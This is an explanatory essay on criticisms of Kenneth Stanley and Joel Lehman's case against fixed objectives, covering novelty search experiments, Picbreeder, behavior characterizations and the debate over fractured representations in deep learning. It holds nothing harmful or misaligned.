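# Criticisms of Kenneth Stanley's case against objectives, and his replies

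## What Stanley and Lehman claim about objectives

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a short book from 2015, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that people who set an ambitious goal, and judge every step by how much closer it seems to bring them, will usually fail to reach it. They came to this view through work on evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed solutions to a problem by repeated selection and random change, and they extend it to science, education and careers. Lehman studied under Stanley at the University of Central Florida. Both now work at Lila Sciences, a company building AI-run laboratories, according to its own profile of their team, *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026).

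Critics have argued that novelty is itself an objective, and that a designer who decides what counts as novel reintroduces a goal. Others point out that deep learning has made great progress by intensively optimizing a single objective, or doubt that results from robots in mazes apply to science funding. Each of these objections concerns a particular step of the argument.

### Deception and stepping stones

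Stanley and Lehman treat achievement as a kind of search. A painter looks for a good picture among all possible pictures, and an engineer looks for a working machine among all possible machines. Most of the possibilities are worthless. An objective, in their sense, is a goal that the searcher fixes in advance and uses to measure progress. A computer needs a formula to do this, called the objective function or fitness function, which scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal.

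Their standard illustration is a robot in a maze. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot from a starting point to a goal. The robot could sense its distance from the walls and the rough direction of the goal. The fitness function was f = b − d, where d is the straight-line distance between the goal and where the robot stopped, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. This works well in an empty room, where a higher score means a better robot. But if the maze has a cul-de-sac that ends just short of the goal, a robot that drives into it scores high, while the algorithm discards a robot that sets off along the true route, because that route at first leads away from the goal and earns a low score. After some generations, nearly the whole population ends up in the cul-de-sac.

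Lehman and Stanley call this deception, meaning that a rising score leads the search into a dead end instead of to the goal. Their other example is the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the weave, so the wearer has to push them together, deeper into the trap, to get free. That inward push is a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. An objective function may fail to reward stepping stones, or may even penalize them.

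Specialists in evolutionary algorithms knew about deception long before 2011 and had remedies for it. Some remedies protect unusual candidates from competition, and others train on a graded series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that a graded series requires the designer to know the stepping stones in advance, and for a hard problem nobody knows them. The algorithm in their maze experiments (NEAT, which grows neural networks from simple to complex) already protected unusual candidates, and it still got stuck.

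### How novelty search works

Their own proposal, novelty search, drops the fitness function and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze it runs like this:

1. The program lets a candidate network drive the robot until time runs out.
2. It records what the robot did as a list of numbers, the behavior characterization, which the designer chooses. Here the list holds only the coordinates of the point where the robot stopped.
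3. It compares this behavior with those of the current population and with an archive of past behaviors, finds the k nearest (the experimenter sets k by trial), and averages the distances to them:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

4. It uses the result, ρ, where the fitness score used to be. Candidates from thinly visited regions therefore leave the most offspring.
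5. If ρ exceeds a set threshold, the program stores the behavior in the archive for good.

In the maze, dist was the squared distance between stopping points. If k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbors scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, while one that stops 10 units from all three scores 100. Once a few more robots have stopped where the second one did, the next to stop there gets a low score, and the archive keeps the search from returning to places it has already explored. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but uses the result only to end the search.

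Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can solve problems, even though the space of possible networks is practically endless, because the space of behaviors is much smaller. Countless different networks steer the robot into the same wall, and they all count as one behavior. Once the easy ways of crashing have been tried, a network can score only by making the robot stop somewhere new, which in a maze takes some skill at getting around walls.

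### The results of 2011

On a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and goal-driven search both succeeded in all 40 runs, though goal-driven search needed about three times as many trials (56,334 on average against 18,274). On a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and goal-driven search in 3. A control that selected parents at random succeeded in 4, so selecting by fitness did no better than random selection on this maze.

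Lehman and Stanley then moved to a simulated two-legged robot, a harder problem in which the objective misleads the search in a less contrived way. Scoring robots by distance tends to favor those that fall the farthest, which doesn't help them learn to walk. The controlling network received only two inputs, one for whether each foot was touching the ground, and each trial ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average and those from goal-driven search 2.88. The best single gaits reached 13.7 and 6.8 meters, respectively. Novelty search did better on average but was far from dependable, since its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 2.57 meters).

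These experiments changed only the reward, so the reward explains the difference in results. They did not compare novelty search with the best goal-driven method of the time, let alone today's, and Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive.

Another test from the same year partly addresses that last worry. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley had a program generate 360 random mazes, with shortest routes between 10 and 100 steps long, and ran each method ten times on every maze. They evolved small computer programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes than either of the other two methods. All three did worse as the mazes grew harder, though novelty search declined less, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley took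 this as tentative support for a more pessimistic idea than the one they had started with, that beyond some level of difficulty, trying to reach one particular target from scratch may be futile by any method.

### Picbreeder

The idea for novelty search came from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students built in 2007 to let visitors breed pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked the ones that appealed, and received a new screen of their mutated offspring. Each image was generated by a small network that computed the shade of every point from its position. Visitors could publish a result, and others could breed from it in a different direction. They had no shared target. The site closed around 2016, but a large part of its output survives. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 9,758 of the published images and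 their ancestry.

Many of these pictures resemble familiar things, such as faces, butterflies and a skull. Stanley was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A few generations later, he had bred a picture of a car. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, traces novelty search back to this episode. Nobody looking for a car would have started from an alien face. Visitors who wanted a particular kind of picture mostly left frustrated.

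Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the absence of a target made the difference. They took six Picbreeder images and made each one the objective for the same algorithm and the same kind of network that had produced it. A formula that measured resemblance to the target replaced human selection. Each image got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation.

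| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs (of 20) that found it again | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The algorithm had made all six images before, so the failure cannot mean that it was incapable of producing them. Woolley and Stanley think a more accurate measure of resemblance would not have helped. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and a measure that is better at recognizing skulls is more likely to reject those shapes.

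The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. Seventy-four generations of 15 images come to about 1,100 candidates, against 4.5 million in each failed run. But the smaller figure counts only the lineage that happened to end in a skull, not everything else visitors were breeding at the time. Also, nobody had set out to breed that skull. Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection and reply that Picbreeder's achievement was to keep producing interesting images, whichever ones they were.

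In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, set the skull as a target and reproduced it exactly. They used gradient descent, the standard training method of deep learning, which adjusts all of a network's weights at once to shrink the error. The trained network was much more disorganized inside than the original, but it hit the target, so the 2011 failure was a failure of evolutionary search toward a single goal, not of goals in general.

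Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models as the visitors, again with no target, and the resulting archive was less varied and less striking than the human one. One human line of descent ran from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, whereas the models reached their car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) reports that the models keep circling back to the same kinds of images, although giving them a range of personalities helped considerably. Removing the objective is evidently not enough, since much depends on who is choosing and how good they are at noticing a lucky accident.

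### The argument of the book

Stanley and Lehman do not number their premises, but the book's case comes down to these:

1. Ambitious goals are deceptive: following a measure of progress toward them leads to dead ends.
2. Nobody can recognize the stepping stones to such a goal in advance, because they do not resemble it.
3. Searches without a final goal do find these stepping stones, because they keep whatever is new or interesting and build on it.
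4. The same holds for human achievement.

It follows, they conclude, that the surest way to something great is to stop demanding any particular great thing.

The first premise depends on what "ambitious" means. In the passages from the book collected in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, an ambitious goal is one that lies more than one stepping stone away, and a problem without deception is trivial. The 2011 papers define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable algorithm fails to solve in reasonable time by following the score. Together these definitions make the premise harder to refute than it looks, because if somebody reaches a hard goal by steadily measuring progress, a defender can always say the goal wasn't ambitious. The claim can still be tested through the prediction behind it, that scores become less informative as goals become more distant. The results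 on random mazes support that prediction, though only for mazes.

The book supports the second premise mostly with examples from the history of technology. The first computers ran on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes, and the microwave oven came out of radar work after Percy Spencer noticed a chocolate bar melting in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman generalize boldly from such cases, suggesting that almost no prerequisite of a major invention came from people who had that invention in mind. Their examples are good, but they chose them in hindsight, and they would also need to count inventions whose parts were developed specifically for them.

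Natural evolution is their largest example for the third premise. Human beings were not a goal of evolution, and nothing about bilateral symmetry, which people inherited from something like a flatworm, suggested what it would lead to. Mathematics, art and technology also lack a final goal, though the people who work in them have many goals of their own. The 2011 chapter also argues that a single fixed goal for such a system would either be deceptive, and progress would halt, or not be deceptive, and innovation would end once the system reached it. Lehman and Stanley call the cases from nature and culture indirect support, and count only the experiments with novelty search as direct support.

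The fourth premise has the least support. No experiment bears on it, and in the book Stanley and Lehman argue for it by analogy and example (rock and roll grew out of jazz and blues without anyone aiming at it) before giving advice about research funding and schools.

Lehman and Stanley also set out a narrow and a broad reading of their whole argument in the chapter. On the narrow reading, people can sometimes reach a goal more effectively by searching for something else. On the broad reading, which is the one they care about, people can steer a search toward a specific and fairly modest target or let it turn up many interesting things that nobody foresaw, but perhaps not both.

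### The limits they set themselves

Critics sometimes attack a cruder version of this position. Stanley and Lehman accept modest objectives, and they say that setting and following a goal makes good sense if it is only a stepping stone away. They also don't recommend wandering at random, which did badly in their own experiments.

They also write in the journal article that novelty search is "not a panacea" and that readers would be wrong to conclude it is "better" than goal-driven search. Novelty search doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary objective function to tune its best results. It also needs an environment that restricts what can happen. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score by moving through empty space in new directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2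 for goal-driven search. They expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physical laws limits the options.

In the book, Stanley and Lehman grant that novelty search fails on the hardest mazes and that mixing novelty with an objective is imperfect too. They then go further than the papers on one point, concluding in a passage that FoAM reproduces that "nothing can reliably reach particular target objectives" once these are ambitious enough.

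## Whether novelty search escapes having an objective

Novelty search scores every candidate and breeds from the highest scorers. To many people, that is what having an objective means, and this criticism came early. In the chapter that reports the random mazes, Lehman and Stanley reply to four common objections: that novelty search is not general, that it fails when the space of behaviors is vast, that comparing candidates with an ever-growing archive takes too much computing, and that novelty is itself an objective.

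Lehman and Stanley answer two of these objections fairly easily. On generality, they expect novelty search to fail in some domains, but point out that by 2011 researchers had also used it to find hidden bugs in models of software and to evolve networks that learn during their lifetimes. On the archive, they had capped its size at 250 entries in the hard maze, overwriting the oldest ones, and the search still succeeded in all 40 runs at about its usual speed. The worry about vast spaces is more serious, and is related to a further objection, that the designer hides the goal in the description of behavior.

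### Novelty as a score to maximize

They answer the charge that novelty is an objective by appealing to the word's usual meaning in their field, where an objective describes an area of the search space that the experimenter wants the search to reach. Novelty describes no such area. A behavior is novel only relative to what the search has already produced, so its score changes as the search goes on. The score also has little to do with the experimenter's actual goal. They add that scientific terms should help people draw distinctions, and they think researchers neglected searches without objectives partly because the field used one name for very different incentives.

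The difference is easy to compute in a corridor. Suppose the corridor runs from 0 to 20, the goal is at 10, and a robot's behavior is the point where it stops. Novelty is the average distance to the two nearest past behaviors (k = 2, with plain distances instead of the squared ones used in the maze experiments). At first the archive holds stops at 1, 2 and 3. Position 9 is 6 units from the nearest stop and 7 from the next, so it scores (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5, while position 0 scores (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Later the archive also includes stops at 8, 9 and 10.

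| Stopping point | Distance from the goal | Novelty with 1, 2, 3 in the archive | Novelty with 8, 9, 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 10.5 |

A score based on distance from the goal ranks position 9 above position 0 throughout. Novelty also ranks 9 higher at first, but later reverses the order because robots have been to 9 by then. Both times, the far end of the corridor has the highest novelty score, and it is as far from the goal as the starting end. Moving the goal to 15 would change every number in the second column and none in the other two.

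Novelty search escapes having an objective in the sense that matters for deception. Its score contains no information about where the goal is, and a cul-de-sac cannot hold the search for long because the score there drops as more robots end up in it. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "objective." Anyone who calls every maximized quantity an objective can call novelty one, and Lehman and Stanley sometimes talk that way themselves. Their journal paper describes a search with "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors." Their argument needs only the narrower sense of the word, a goal fixed in advance and used to measure progress.

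Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, makes the objection more specific by looking for the objective in the archive. Wiegand argues that novelty search may have no preferred robot, but its rules favor an archive that spreads across the whole space without crowding its members together. He takes novelty search to be working toward what geometry calls an ε-net. In an ε-net, every point of the space lies within a distance ε of some member, which makes the set an ε-cover, and any two members are more than ε apart, which makes it an (ε/2)-packing.

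To test this, Wiegand ran a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, with seven combinations of population sizes and 50 runs of each. In all seven, coverage stopped improving within 500 generations while the measure of packing kept rising. Coverage improved for longer in a version that bred directly from the archive. Wiegand concludes that novelty search can converge, although its inventors describe it as divergent.

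This result calls for caution. The simplified algorithm compared genomes directly, whereas Lehman and Stanley base much of their case on comparing behaviors, though Wiegand replies that this makes no difference to whether an objective exists. Wiegand also estimates packing as half the largest distance between two archive members, but the definition uses the smallest distance, so the rising curve may partly reflect an archive that is still spreading out. Even if the result holds, novelty search would have an objective only for the collection as a whole and not for the individual robot, because the ideal archive for a maze is the same wherever the goal is.

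In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) take up Wiegand's point from a friendlier position. The two Oxford mathematicians share Stanley and Lehman's distrust of preset objectives, but they hold that novelty search has "meta-objectives" of reaching far across the space and leaving no large holes in it. These aims conflict. When they bred only from the newest members of an archive, the archive grew more efficiently but tended to leave gaps in its interior. The conflict gets worse as the number of dimensions rises. In six dimensions, an archive built by random additions filled about 0.5 percent of the volume, against 37 percent for the best possible packing. A searcher therefore has to decide how much thoroughness to give up for reach, and needs some criterion besides novelty to do so.

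### Would a good planner seek novelty anyway?

Some critics accept that novelty search has no goal but deny that this is an advantage. In online discussion of the 2011 chapter, they have argued that a capable planner with a goal would seek novelty anyway, because learning more usually helps it reach its goal. The goal-driven search in the chapter could not do this, because it bred from whatever scored best at the moment and could not accept a low score for the sake of what it might learn. Other methods, such as Bayesian optimization, weigh the result they expect from a trial against the information it would provide. The critics add that if someone proved aimless search superior, a planner would have good reason to use it.

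Defenders in the same discussion doubt that such a planner would win when computing power is scarce. They note that living things are not ideal planners, yet evolution has favored them. They also ask what would follow if searching for novel search methods worked better than a planner's search for good ones. The 2011 experiments cannot settle the question because neither method tested could plan.

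Stanley and Lehman's second premise suggests another reply, though this is an inference and not taken from their papers. A planner has to estimate which new information will help with its goal. If the stepping stones to a distant goal do not resemble it, those estimates will be worst for the most ambitious goals. The planner could still explore for exploration's sake, but then the goal would do little to guide it. The strength of this reply depends on how well a planner can judge the value of information it does not yet have, and a result from robots that cannot plan is weak evidence about that.

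### The goal in the behavior characterization

Bowman and Grindrod also ask how the searcher decided which space to search. In the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by where it stopped. If they had instead recorded how often it turned, novelty search would have rewarded new amounts of turning. They explain in the journal paper that they chose the stopping point because the task is about reaching a certain location, not how the robot gets there. The description leaves out where the goal is, but Lehman and Stanley knew that the goal was a location when they chose it.

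The overlap is even closer in some later work. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, used a task in which simulated robots had to pass through a gate before it closed. The fitness function and the first entry in the hand-made behavior characterization both counted the robots that escaped, though the fitness function also included a smaller term for time. Gomes and colleagues warn that a designer's intuition can bias the search, because the designer may not know beforehand which traits are worth exploring.

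Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) make a broader objection in *Agent Spaces*. They argue that because a person has to supply the behavior function, everything about the results of novelty search, including their diversity and performance, depends on that person's beliefs. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure "must be fitted to the domain." Raisbeck and colleagues think this advice makes it nearly impossible to separate the merits of the algorithm from those of the person applying it.

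*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) probably gives the fairest account of what the designer has to know. The designer must know which features of behavior affect fitness, but not how they affect it. In the maze experiment, the designer had to know that position matters, but not which positions lead to the goal. A graded series of tasks would require that second kind of knowledge.

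Their analysis nevertheless ties a good behavior characterization closely to the goal. Any practical characterization treats many different genomes as the same behavior. Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that whether this helps depends on the genomes' prospects, meaning how likely their descendants are to reach each level of fitness after a given number of generations. If two genomes have the same prospects, treating them as different wastes effort, because the search explores both. But if their prospects are very different, treating them as the same can make the search overlook the promising one. Experiments in an artificial problem and several mazes supported this account. The ideal characterization therefore depends on the fitness function, even though the algorithm never uses that function. Kistemaker and Whiteson do not suggest calculating these prospects for a real task, since anyone who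 knew them would already have solved it.

### What happened when the description changed

Lehman and Stanley tried several other descriptions of the robot's behavior on the hard maze. In one test they recorded its position 200 times during its run, which gave 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the maze with no significant loss of speed. They credit this partly to NEAT, which tends to produce simple behaviors before chaotic ones. The result is good evidence that a long description doesn't have to make novelty search hopeless, but weaker evidence about whether the description hides a goal, because all 400 numbers were still positions.

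They also made the description cruder by laying a grid over the maze and treating robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only four of 960 runs, spread across 24 grids of different fineness, failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. With the worst grid, which had 16 squares, the search took about 117,000 trials on average, roughly three times as many as with exact positions. Novelty search evidently does not need a precise description, as long as places far apart are still described differently.

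The most informative test used the fitness score as the behavior characterization, so a robot counted as novel if it stopped at a new distance from the goal. If novelty search worked only because the behavior characterization contained information about the goal, this version should have done very well. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when stopping points were used and 3 for goal-driven search. Lehman and Stanley attribute the drop to treating all points at the same distance from the goal as the same behavior. A robot that stops in a dead end can therefore prevent one on the true route from counting as novel. Using stopping points distinguishes between these robots, which helps for a reason other than closeness to the goal.

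Novelty search solved the maze with missing outer walls in only 5 of 100 runs, which shows the limits of this defense. The search still described each robot's behavior by where it stopped, but this relevant description was not enough without walls to restrict where a robot could stop.

Cuccu and Gomez found the same weakness in *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011). On a task with a much larger space of solutions than earlier studies had used, selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for fitness. Gomes and colleagues cite this result, along with work by the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret, when they warn that novelty search can do badly if the behavior space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task. This warning is probably compatible with the 400-number test, despite the apparent conflict. A list of 400 positions allows for an enormous number of behaviors in theory,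 but a robot inside a walled maze can produce comparatively few of them.

The objection is therefore partly right. The designer chooses what kind of difference in behavior counts as novel, and in the published experiments that choice usually came from knowing the task. But the designer does not set a direction for the search, and novelty search works poorly when behavior is described only by progress toward the goal.

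### Changes to the method

Several later methods build some direction back into novelty search. The smallest change is to add a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet to be kept. In minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, candidates that fail the condition get a novelty score of zero, and the rest compete on novelty as before. In the maze without outer walls, for example, a designer could give no credit to robots that end up outside. Lehman and Stanley compare this to nature, where an organism has to reproduce but can live in any number of ways. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that the method uses knowledge of the task to shrink the behavior space. Using it means accepting that novelty search needs boundaries, which the designer must set if the maze doesn't have them. A minimal criterion isn't an objective in Stanley and Lehman's sense,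 because it doesn't rank the surviving candidates by progress, though a criterion that the designer kept tightening would come close.

Mouret rewarded novelty and fitness together. According to Lehman and Stanley, he reproduced their maze results and found that novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while the combination produced more exact solutions. His method treats novelty as one of two objectives in the technical sense, and Lehman and Stanley recommend it without disputing the term. Cuccu and Gomez also found that novelty could improve a fitness-based search by keeping its population diverse.

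Quality-diversity algorithms, which Stanley helped to develop, collect many kinds of solution and improve each within its kind. A common version divides the behavior space into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. In a maze, each cell might be a patch of floor, and the program might keep the robot that reached it fastest. A robot in a cul-de-sac can then replace only a slower robot in the same cul-de-sac, not one that has set off along the correct route. These algorithms rely on measuring performance, but they compare only candidates that are already alike. The designer still has to choose the cells and the measure of quality.

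Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on the designer to choose how behavior is described. Gomes and colleagues had the designer list the objects in a task and their properties, from which a program derived the behavior characterization. For the gate task it used 21 numbers, compared with four in the hand-made version. They compared the two kinds in three tasks for groups of robots, with 20 runs of each method. The hand-made descriptions led to slightly better solutions in two of the tasks, and both kinds beat selection by fitness alone. The study shows that novelty search can work without a hand-made description, but it doesn't test whether the search can work without a goal, because every version of novelty search in the comparison also selected for fitness. Raisbeck and colleagues examine a more general option, describing an agent by how it acts in a fixed set of situations, and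 concede that somebody still has to choose the situations.

In a learned behavior space, a neural network compresses raw observations, such as camera images, into a few numbers, and novelty search measures distances between those numbers. The designer therefore needs to know much less about the task. Bowman and Grindrod describe one such method, which learns a compact encoding of its environment and looks for novelty in that encoding. Its developers train the encoder with ordinary objective functions, so objectives still determine what counts as different.

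Even with a learned description, novelty search can still reward differences that no person would care about. Lehman and Stanley noticed in 2011 that it can go on producing robots that stop at slightly different points long after one has reached the goal, and they admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming. A more recent remedy is to use an AI model trained on human writing or pictures to identify what is interesting. Lehman and Stanley have both worked on OMNI, which uses a language model to select tasks worth learning next.

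Such a judge has no particular target, but part of the 2011 reply doesn't apply to it, because it favors regions of the space that resemble what people have already found interesting, and its preferences need not change as the search goes on. The AI-run versions of Picbreeder lacked variety. Relying on a single fixed taste was probably part of the problem, since using a range of personalities helped in one version.

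## Whether the success of deep learning refutes the claim

To build the language models that now help judge what is interesting, developers used the method Stanley and Lehman distrust, which is to fix a score in advance and measure progress by it. They first trained large neural networks to reduce a single score, the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next piece of a text. They then trained the networks further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approved.

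If scores become less informative as goals become more distant, this method should have stalled early. Instead, the networks learned to translate, write software and prove theorems, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss, the score these networks are trained to reduce, falls in a regular way as developers add data, computing power and connections. Even Kumar and colleagues, who question how well such models are organized internally, accept that performance clearly improves with scale.

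The mathematical results are the hardest to reconcile with the book's claim. A famous conjecture is a goal set long ago, usually many steps from anything known at the time. A defender can answer that by 2026 other people had laid the stepping stones, so each proof was only one step away. That may be true of some of the proofs, but nobody could have shown it beforehand, and a defender could explain away any success in the same way.

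Picbreeder's skull also supports the objection. Evolution failed to reproduce the skull in all 20 runs that targeted it, but gradient descent succeeded after Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a denser, layered one. They converted it because gradient descent had also failed on the original architecture. The same target can therefore be deceptive for one search and easy for another that has more connections to adjust, so experiments that evolved small networks cannot show how far gradient descent will get in a network with billions of connections.

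### Where the abilities came from

One possible reply is that predicting text is a different goal from intelligence. As developers reduced prediction error, models gained abilities that the error does not directly measure, which looks like finding something by searching for something else. This reply is inferred from the book, not taken from Stanley and Lehman's papers, and it is fairly weak. Companies kept reducing the error because they expected broader abilities to follow, and a substitute goal that reliably produces the desired result is not deceptive. Later training also rewards some of the desired abilities directly.

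One can also infer from the book that deep learning's ingredients were developed for other purposes, as vacuum tubes were before they went into computers. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and the researchers who introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, were working on machine translation. This history is a good illustration of how the field reached its starting point, but it explains little of what happened next, when companies deliberately pursued lower loss at great expense.

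A better reply starts from an analogy by Kumar and colleagues, who compare the evolved skull network to a human brain and the network trained to copy it to a language model trained to mimic the brain's output. The copy learned from the correct color of every point in an image that Picbreeder visitors had found without a skull to copy. Language models likewise learned from centuries of writing that nobody produced in pursuit of one objective. Gradient descent may be very good at absorbing what an open-ended culture has already discovered. This explains much of what the models know, but not proofs that nobody had written down.

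### Two networks that draw the same skull

Stanley and Lehman's most developed reply is that correct output can hide poor internal structure. They argued this with Kumar and Clune in May 2025 against what they call representational optimism, the belief that good internal representations develop on their own as developers add data and computing power. A representation here is the way a network's intermediate steps encode what it has learned.

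Picbreeder networks are unusually easy to inspect, because recording one neuron's activity at every point of the image gives a picture of what that neuron computes. Kumar and colleagues took the layered version of the skull network, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to output the right color at every point. They did the same for two other Picbreeder images.

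The two skulls look identical, but the networks that generate them differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network encodes the same regularity several times in disconnected places, and "entangled" means that features which should vary independently affect each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

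They then changed one weight at a time, a little further at each step, and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues printed only selected examples, which they tried to choose fairly for both networks, but also published the full set.

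These sweeps are the strongest part of the evidence because they show what a learner could reach by making small changes to each network. Such changes turn the evolved skull into other skulls but mostly ruin the trained one. Kumar and colleagues argue that the same defect in a large model could hold back generalization, creativity and further learning, especially at the frontier of knowledge, where there is little data to learn from.

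Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later versions inherited the symmetry, while gradient descent was applied directly to the finished picture. The networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved toward fixed targets in 2011 were also more bloated than the Picbreeder originals. Since the same evolutionary algorithm produced both, the use of a target seems partly responsible. But Picbreeder's algorithm also starts with small networks and grows them, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how much that contributed.

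### From small networks to language models

The networks in this comparison have dozens to hundreds of connections. In *Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem*, a Jim Rutt Show interview about the paper, Stanley concedes that nobody yet knows how widespread the problem is in models with billions of connections. Each small network also learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network that had to draw many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, but they leave this for later experiments.

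The evidence that Kumar and colleagues draw from language models is indirect. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025 its successor GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed when the list consisted of words. Such errors suggest that the models use separate procedures for what ought to be one task. But when an error disappears in a newer model, Kumar and colleagues say that the model may have unified its procedures or may merely have covered more cases. They therefore count failures as support for their hypothesis without counting later successes against it.

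Stanley says on The Jim Rutt Show that some detractors admit the trained network looks terrible but suspect it may be good in a way that people don't understand. He finds this implausible because entanglement is a bad way to organize anything, and he points to the ruined skulls in the sweeps. Other readers complain that the paper offers no measure of fracture. He agrees that a measure would be better, but thinks the pictures are alarming enough to discuss without one. That is reasonable for the skull, but there are no such pictures for a language model, so the lack of a measure matters much more there.

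There is also direct evidence on the other side. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. They merged the five outputs into a single symbol at each step, so the data did not show that there were separate parts. Describing each process takes two dimensions. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, and they ended up using about 10 dimensions. Early in training, they tended to separate the processes even when the processes were not fully independent and separating them made the predictions worse.

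This refutes any general claim that minimizing a fixed error score produces entanglement. It is less informative about fracture, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether a network encodes the same regularity more than once, and their data were synthetic. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the optimists' view of scale. On puzzles that require an intermediate step, the larger of two Gemma 2 models from Google had a clear internal mechanism for finding that step, and the smaller one had only a weak, noisy version.

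### Better structure without open-ended search

The most important evidence against the 2025 argument comes from Stanley and Lehman themselves. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper that both men co-wrote, improved the internal structure of networks without giving up gradient descent. While the main network trains, a small second network tries to compress the activity of its neurons and then reconstruct it. The main network has to minimize

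$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

where L_task is the usual error, L_aux is the second network's reconstruction error, and λ sets how much that error counts. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so it raises the total. The second network learns mainly from the activity it already reconstructs well, since otherwise it might adapt to the mess instead of discouraging it.

Trained this way, a network drew the Picbreeder butterfly almost exactly as before, and its internal patterns were visibly more regular. Sheppard and colleagues also tested division modulo 97, a task on which small transformers first memorize the training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. With this method, learning to solve new examples took about a twelfth as many steps as with the usual remedy of keeping the weights small. That figure counts only the main network's training steps, not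 total computation, and both tasks are tiny.

Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 paper hinted at a need for open-ended search, and they say that a well-chosen addition to gradient descent may be enough. This concession is substantial because the argument from the skull linked poor structure to the pursuit of an objective, but here the researchers improved the structure by adding a term to the objective function. Even if large language models are badly fractured, the cause may be the particular objectives developers chose rather than the use of an objective at all.

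Sheppard and colleagues find clues in both directions about how fractured models' internal representations are. Other researchers have found orderly internal structures for days of the week, colors and counting. But GPT-5, released in 2025, followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and sparsely covered ones badly. This would fit most of the findings so far, and the worry about the frontier of knowledge would remain. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Sheppard and colleagues reply that describing a representation is different from judging whether it is a good one.

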